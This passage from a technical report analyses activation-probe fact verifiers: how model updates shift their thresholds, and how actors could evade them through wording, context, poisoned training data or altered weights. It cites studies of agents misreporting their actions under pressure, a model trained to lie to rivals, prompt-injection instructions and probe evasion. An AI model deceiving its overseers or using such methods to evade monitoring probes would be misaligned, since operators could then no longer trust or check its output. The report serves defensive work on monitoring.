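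With at least 50% false data, the reversal appeared in roughly the last third of the 3-billion-parameter model's 36 layers. On a question about the fastest animal, for example, the logits favoured "cheetah" until layer 26 and then shifted towards "tiger". This is only weak evidence that a truth probe in the middle layers would still classify statements correctly. The logits already strongly favoured "cheetah" before the first layer, where the last token's activation contains nothing about the question, so a positive value in the early layers needn't reflect knowledge. Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe, which read a layer less than halfway through its model, still labelled most of the learned falsehoods true.

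Churina and colleagues then replaced the retrained model's activation at the end of a question with the one from a clean version. This restored the preference for the true answer in at most 56.8% of cases, and it worked best in the late layers. But replacing an activation near the last layer comes close to copying the clean model's output, so success there is weak evidence about where the model stores a fact. The method also needs a copy of the clean model, which an operator could use to answer the question directly.

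Scores on TruthfulQA mostly stayed stable, so a benchmark of general truthfulness can miss falsehoods on particular subjects. But scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell sharply even with 10% false data. The reversals also tended to happen abruptly between one saved version and the next, so a good result on one version is weak evidence that the next will do well.

### Why an old threshold stops fitting

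Harmless updates can also degrade a frozen probe. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two models before and after twelve kinds of update. The probes detected harmful requests, personal data and similar properties, not truth. Storing the model's weights at lower precision reduced a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Refitting the probe recovered a median of 98% of the loss, so the updates had mostly changed how the model represented the information rather than removed it.

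But AUROC can't show whether the old threshold still fits. Suppose a verifier's reversed scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for true claims and on 3 for false ones. A threshold of 2.33 wrongly flags 1% of true claims. An update then moves every score by the same amount:

| Scores after the update | True claims flagged | False claims caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
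| Unchanged | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| All 1 higher | 9.2% | 95% | 0.98 |
| All 1 lower | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

The ranking holds, but the false positive rate changes a lot. A strict threshold lies in the thin tail of the true claims' scores, so a small shift in those scores moves many more true claims past it.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found the same pattern in real updates. They ran 18 tests on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each test they fitted a linear probe for harmful prompts on the old version, set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the new version. The table shows five of the results. The first three rows use different prompts from the last two, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

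| Update | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat version | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat version | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| OLMo-2-7B, one training stage to the next | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
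| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's ratio is higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the prompts.) The rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests and fell to less than half in one, but AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. None of the 18 probes had deteriorated by Duan's criteria, which use AUROC.

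Most of the failures came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model. Shire and Kim caution that those tests also used a different prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the cause. A looser threshold isn't necessarily safer. With a target of flagging 5% of harmless prompts, the rate at least doubled in only five tests, but on the first Mistral update it rose about fivefold, to roughly a quarter.

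A probe's accuracy can drop even more on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. At one middle layer, the same Mistral update raised the share of these prompts that the probe flagged from 5.3% to 48%. After an update, a fact verifier might similarly flag more true claims that sound false, though Shire and Kim didn't test truth probes.

Small updates can also disrupt a probe. When Shire and Kim fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves, safety training changed the false positive rate much more than general training did, and the change was largest after only 25 steps. If truth probes behave the same way, training a model to be more factual may disrupt them more than unrelated training would.

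### Checking a probe after an update

The false positive rate depends only on the threshold and the scores of harmless prompts. An operator who has kept the harmless prompts used to set the threshold can run them through the new version and count how many the probe flags, without any new labels.

Shire and Kim also tested whether the average and spread of those scores are enough to explain the change. If the harmless scores had average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it, their model converts each old score x into

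x′ = μ₁ + (x − μ₀) × σ₁/σ₀

In the bell-curve example, suppose the average rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2. The threshold of 2.33 is then (2.33 − 0.5)/1.2 ≈ 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the false positive rate rises from 1% to about 6.4%. In 63 tests with predictions fixed in advance, a model that accounted for both changes came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change 90.5% of the time, compared with 73% for a model that accounted only for the shift in the average.

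The same two numbers also provide a warning. The operator estimates the new false positive rate from a bell curve and raises an alarm if it has at least doubled or halved. Shire and Kim compared this with other checks in 156 tests at different layers, counting an update as damaging if the actual rate had doubled or halved:

| Check | Damaging changes flagged | Other changes cleared |
|---|---|---|
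| Duan's AUROC criteria | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored harmless prompts flagged | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Statistical test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The definition of damage favours checks that measure the false positive rate, and the 156 tests come from only seven updates. Still, the AUROC criteria missed nearly all the failures that would matter to an operator with a fixed threshold. The test for any change in scores raised too many false alarms, because scores can change without moving many harmless prompts across the threshold.

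Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target in all nine tests, but didn't always restore detection. After the first Mistral update, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, compared with 40% before the update.

If the ranking itself has deteriorated, the operator can refit the probe or try Duan's less demanding repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled texts through both versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This recovered at least half the lost AUROC in all 111 damaged cases. The operator still needs to check the threshold afterwards. When Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, the false positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one kind and in 13 of 27 with the other.

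### What these checks can miss

For a fact verifier, the stored prompts would be claims known to be true. They can reveal a general shift in scores but can easily miss a falsehood about a single subject. Suppose the probe flags 10 of 1,000 true claims before an update. The model then learns a falsehood that contradicts five of the other claims, and the probe flags those five as well. The total rises from 10 to 15, which won't trigger an alarm set to go off when the total doubles. Comparing the verdicts claim by claim would show five new flags on the same subject, but only because the operator had included claims about it.

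Shire and Kim report that someone who controlled an update could reduce detection of one category of harmful prompt without triggering either the AUROC criteria or the estimated-rate check. The drop did show up in tests on labelled harmful prompts from each category. A fact verifier's operator could likewise keep known false claims, as well as true ones, on each important subject to check for similar drops.

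Slocum and colleagues found other signs of a learned falsehood. The average difference between the old and new models' activations on unrelated web text often contained information about the false claim. The model also often mentioned the claim when asked whether it had any surprising beliefs. The strength of these signs depended on how the researchers had trained the model, so their absence is only weak evidence that a model has not learned a falsehood.

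| What has changed | What the operator may notice | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have shifted | The probe flags more or fewer known true claims across many subjects | A new threshold |
| The truth direction has moved | The probe ranks known true and false claims less accurately | Realigning or refitting the probe |
| The model has learned a falsehood | Verdicts change on one subject | Evidence from outside the model |

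An operator who keeps the old version can also run new claims through both and look up the ones where the verdicts differ. The disagreement doesn't show which version is right, since the update may have corrected an old mistake. If both versions learned the same falsehood, both will give the same wrong verdict. The old version can't serve as a comparison for events after its training data ends, such as the uprising against Assad, so the operator has to consult a reliable outside source.

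## What a motivated actor could do to a probe-based fact verifier

How someone can get a false claim past a verifier depends mostly on what they control. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by the attacker's capabilities. A presentation by Vassilev lists these as control of the training data, control of the model or its source code, and the ability to send queries. With a fact verifier, almost anyone can choose the claim's wording. Some actors may also control the text or evidence around it, the data that the model will learn from, or, in very few cases, the model's weights.

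As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of anyone deploying a fact verifier built on activation probes or trying to defeat one. The probes that Kramár and colleagues helped to deploy detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Goodfire uses hallucination probes as a training reward to teach a model to correct or retract invented details. vLLM (2025), an open-source project for running language models, describes a hallucination checker meant for production, but its first stage is a separate text classifier. Any estimate of the risk therefore rests on laboratory results, many of them for probes that detect something other than truth.

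The closest research system is INTRA, from *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026), which scores single claims from any source. At each middle layer, INTRA takes a weighted average of the activations over the claim's tokens and applies a linear probe, then combines the layers' scores. The researchers trained it on claims from one set of questions and tested it on nine datasets. Except for the last row, the table gives averages over those datasets and three small models.

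| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Marks and Tegmark's difference of means | 0.678 |
| Azaria and Mitchell's probe | 0.680 |
| Probability that the model gives to the claim's text | 0.688 |
| Asking the model | 0.720 |
| INTRA | 0.733 |
| Asking the model, with search results | 0.775 |
| Asking GPT-4.1, a much larger model, without search results | 0.840 |

The older probes did no better than the probability the model assigns to the claim's text, which needs no training. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters. Nobody wrote the claims in these tests to fool INTRA, yet its AUROC of 0.733 means that it ranks a false claim above a true one in about one in four pairs. Many false claims would therefore pass even if their authors didn't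 try to evade it.

### Why AUROC hides missed claims

AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The part of the curve with a false positive rate below 1% contributes at most 0.01 to that area. A probe could therefore catch nothing at a false positive rate of 1% and still have an AUROC of 0.99.

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) comes fairly close to this. The researchers gave AI agents everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had done. The researchers ran the transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations to detect reports that the record contradicted. On transcripts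 from Gemini agents, the probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only 18.9% of such reports.

As an illustration, suppose a fact verifier had the same rates and checked 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 were false:

| False positive rate | True positive rate | False claims caught | False claims missed | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 189 | 811 | 90 |
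| 2% | 56.8% | 568 | 432 | 180 |
| 5% | 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 450 |

The poor result at 1% is compatible with the high AUROC. Joining the three points and the two ends of the curve with straight lines gives an area of about 0.978.

A real fact verifier's rates could be very different. The probe detected misreporting by an agent, not false claims by outsiders, and the test had only 37 positive cases. It caught seven of them at a 1% false positive rate, so its true detection rate could plausibly be from 9% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues also counted detections per transcript but false alarms per turn. Their transcripts averaged 16 turns, so a rate of 1% per turn could mean a false alarm in about 15% of harmless transcripts, if the turns were independent. False alarms would also add up for a verifier that checks whole articles. With 50 true claims in an article and the same 1% rate for each claim,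 the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

AUROC also measures how well a probe ranks randomly chosen false claims against true ones, but a motivated actor can look for the subject, language or phrasing where the probe misses most. An operator therefore needs the true positive rate for each of these at the threshold in use.

### When the actor controls only the wording

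An author writing about something obscure or very recent may not need to mislead the probe, because the model may not encode the relevant facts.

The evidence on truth probes comes from texts that nobody designed to fool them. Haller and colleagues found that truth probes get worse on unfamiliar text, even after refitting. Vazhentsev and colleagues found large gaps between languages. They tested five methods, and in the five languages with enough claims to compare, each language's best method had an AUROC between 0.59 (Portuguese) and 0.71 (Romanian). INTRA was the best method only for Georgian, with an AUROC of 0.64.

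The evidence that crafted text can get past a probe comes mainly from monitors for harmful requests, and it is hard to know how well it applies to fact verification. Someone disguising a harmful request still needs the model to understand it and give a useful answer, while someone submitting a false claim needs nothing from the model and so has more freedom to change the text. But human readers still have to understand and believe the claim, and a short claim has few words to change. It is unclear which of these differences matters more.

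The operator still controls the model, the probe and the threshold, and can regain some control of the wording by having a language model restate every claim in a plain, standard form before the probe scores it. The author's phrasing would then matter less. This requires an extra model call per claim, and a careless restatement could change what the claim means. The operator could also decline to label claims in languages where the probe does badly.

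*Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba et al., 2025) divides attacks on fact-checking systems into those on claims, on evidence, and on claim-evidence pairs. A probe that scores claims without evidence is exposed only to attacks on claims. Even there, the published defences address only 10 of the 38 kinds of attack the survey counts, and those defences were built for systems that also read evidence.

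### When the actor controls the surrounding text or the evidence

Context can mislead a truth probe trained only on cooperative conversations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* tests this with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the expected answer always match with an ally and always differ with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could learn to detect either one.

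The paper used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to every rival. A probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 at the last layer when tested on conversations with rivals, so it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000. The paper doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the larger training set. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may only be detecting a copy of it, which is much easier than detecting whether a claim about the world is true.

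Other evidence on truth probes is mixed. Lampinen and colleagues saw a probe's verdicts reverse during long conversations. But *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (2025) reports that activations still contained useful information about which statements were correct when "I think the answer is false" was added to every question and, in a separate test, when models were given worked examples whose answer was always "False".

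Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, trained probes on ordinary runs of AI agents to detect mistakes in using tools, then tested them on runs that contained hostile instructions. For Qwen2.5-14B, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.695 to 0.431 when the instructions were meant to override the system's own, while the AUROC of a simple measure of the model's uncertainty about its next tokens rose from 0.736 to 0.758. In the other eight combinations of model and hostile condition, the probe's AUROC changed by less than 0.08. This is weak evidence about fact verifiers, because whether a tool call is right depends on the task, which hostile text can confuse, whereas a fact such as which country Bissau is in doesn't depend on the conversation.

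An operator can remove most of this control by scoring each claim in a fresh context. But if the verifier also searches for evidence, an actor who can publish web pages may regain some control. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) shows how a probe can use evidence. A separate model, called the observer, processes the retrieved passages, a question and a finished answer together. A linear probe on the observer's activations predicts whether the answer contains anything that the passages don't support. Across four observers, the probe's AUROC was 0.879 to 0.894, while asking the same observers directly gave 0.418 to 0.728.

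This probe measures whether a passage supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. An actor can therefore use a false passage that agrees with the claim to mislead the verifier without evading the probe, since "supported" is then the correct output. The operator's main defence is to choose which sources count and how many independent ones must agree. According to Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, published defences cover only 2 of 13 kinds of attack on evidence. One defence combines two search methods so that relevant pages rank above distracting ones. The other trains the system to notice when a crucial piece of evidence is missing, which improved its score on that task by up to 16.8 points.

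Defences against attacks on claim-evidence pairs are meant to stop a system from predicting the verdict from the claim's wording. One defence trains a second classifier on claims alone and subtracts its output from the full system's, so that the verdict depends more on the evidence. An operator could do the same with a probe's score.

### When the actor controls what the model learns

Someone who publishes enough false text may get a future model to learn a falsehood, which even a good probe would then label true. The evidence is more direct than for the other kinds of access, because Slocum and colleagues tested an ordinary truth probe on falsehoods that a model had learned through extra training. But they chose all the documents for that training. An outsider can't decide how much of a developer's data their text will make up or whether it will survive filtering, and has to wait for the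 next model. The operator decides when to adopt that model and can test it on known claims first.

The labelled claims that the operator uses to train the probe are another possible target. Barcelos and colleagues needed only 200, so a few wrong labels could matter. Random mistakes do little harm to a difference-of-means probe. If a share ε of the labels in each group is wrong at random, the weights become, on average,

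w′ = (1 − 2ε) × (mean(true) − mean(false))

If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the probe's weight vector w gets 20% shorter but keeps its direction. Mistakes concentrated on one subject are worse because they can also change the direction of w. An operator who takes labels from user reports should therefore check those labels separately for each subject.

### When the actor controls the weights

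An employee, or the supplier of a model that the operator downloads, could train the model to change the activations that particular claims produce. Most of the evidence that this can defeat a frozen probe comes from probes for harmful requests, harmful answers, cheating or lies. In many of those experiments, the model also had to keep up the unwanted behaviour during training, a constraint that doesn't apply to a fact verifier's model. Evading a truth probe this way is therefore plausible, and perhaps easier, but this is inferred from those experiments rather than shown by them.

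The operator of a fact verifier has an advantage over a company monitoring its own chatbot, because a verifier doesn't have to run on the newest model or on the model that wrote the text, as the observer in *Grounding Probes* shows. The operator can keep one tested copy of a model for years and check each time the system starts that the file's cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does) still matches. A match shows that nobody has changed the file since the test, but not that the model was sound when tested. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) presents an open-source scanner that checks a model's activations for signs that someone has altered its safety training, but it doesn't check what the model represents as true.

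The operator should also treat the software settings as part of the tested system. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally stored numbers at one precision during training and another during use, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16.

### Retrieving evidence

Searching for evidence can correct a falsehood the model has learned and fill gaps in its knowledge. The results on AVeriTeC suggest that no bare-claim probe can do either. When Vazhentsev and colleagues asked a model to verify claims, adding five search results raised its AUROC from 0.720 to 0.775. Asking with search results took about 20 times as much computing time as INTRA, and searches can add a few hundred milliseconds to several seconds per claim.

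On Llama 3.1, INTRA matched asking the model with search results, at 0.777. An operator may still need search, because many of the test claims were simple facts from sources such as Wikipedia, and a motivated actor is more likely to push recent or disputed claims.

vLLM estimates that about 35% of queries in production don't need fact-checking, and its first classifier filters them out so its detector doesn't have to check them. For the rest, the detector takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of evidence and 365 milliseconds with 16,000.

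Evidence doesn't remove the problem of rare errors, either. In the *Grounding Probes* test, two language models produced unsupported content in only about 10% of their answers, and for those models the probe's F1 score fell to about 0.40. F1 combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. For example, a probe would score 0.40 if it caught 70% of the unsupported answers and wrongly flagged 20% of the supported ones, and only 28% of its flags would be correct.

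### Sending claims to people

A verifier could automatically label the highest-scoring claims false and have people check the uncertain ones. In the illustration with 10,000 claims, people checking everything between the 1% and 5% thresholds would review 811 false claims and 360 true ones. This would take about 290 hours, assuming 15 minutes per claim. It would catch all the remaining false claims in the illustration but, like any cascade, would miss a claim worded to score below the lower threshold.

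To find these false claims, people also need to check a random sample of the claims the verifier accepts, since an actor can't avoid random selection by changing a claim's wording. Suppose an actor gets 50 false claims accepted among about 8,600. A 1% sample would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 5.8%, or 500 claims, which would take another 125 hours to check.

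### Keeping scores private

Publishing only the verdict, without the score, keeps an author from seeing how close a claim came to passing. Limiting how often someone can submit versions of the same claim also helps. In the earlier example, where each rewording had a 5% chance of passing, cutting the tries from 20 to 5 lowers the chance that at least one passes from 64% to 23%.

Secrecy has drawbacks for honest users. Someone whose true claim is labeled false can't tell whether the score was near the cutoff, and outside researchers can't check the system for bias. Secrecy also offers little protection if the actor can build a good copy of the verifier. Rathmayr and colleagues released their code and trained probes, which lets others test their results. But if an operator used one of those probes unchanged, anyone could compute its scores on their own computer.

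### Auditing the probe

An audit can easily test the wrong thing. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a probe for malicious instructions placed in screenshots given to a computer-using agent. The probe separated screenshots with a malicious banner from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's text with gibberish of the same length, colour and position, they found no clear sign that the probe could tell the two banners apart, though they had only 20 test cases. When the instructions were in a page's text instead, four simple numbers, including the change in the prompt's length, separated the two groups perfectly, while the probe scored only 0.705 and 0.771.

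Their method carries over well to fact verification, although their probes didn't detect truth. An auditor can pair each false claim with a true one on the same subject, in the same style and of about the same length. If the probe can't tell which claim in each pair is true, it was probably relying on something other than truth.

The audit also needs hostile contexts. In another experiment, *The Truth Was Never Gone* tested two probes on the same Llama model. Both were perfect on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, however, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. An auditor who used only cooperative conversations would have approved both.

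The main cost is labelled claims. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

claims. A true positive rate near 50% takes about 1,070 false claims to measure to within 3 points. A false positive rate near 1% takes about 4,200 true claims to measure to within 0.3 points. At 15 minutes each, labelling all of them would take about 1,300 hours, and separate figures for each subject or language would take several times as long. Public collections could supply many of the claims. FACTors, for example, has more than 118,000 from fact-checkers' reports. But an actor can study a public collection, and later models may learn its verdicts in training, so the operator also needs a private set and has to keep adding new claims to it.
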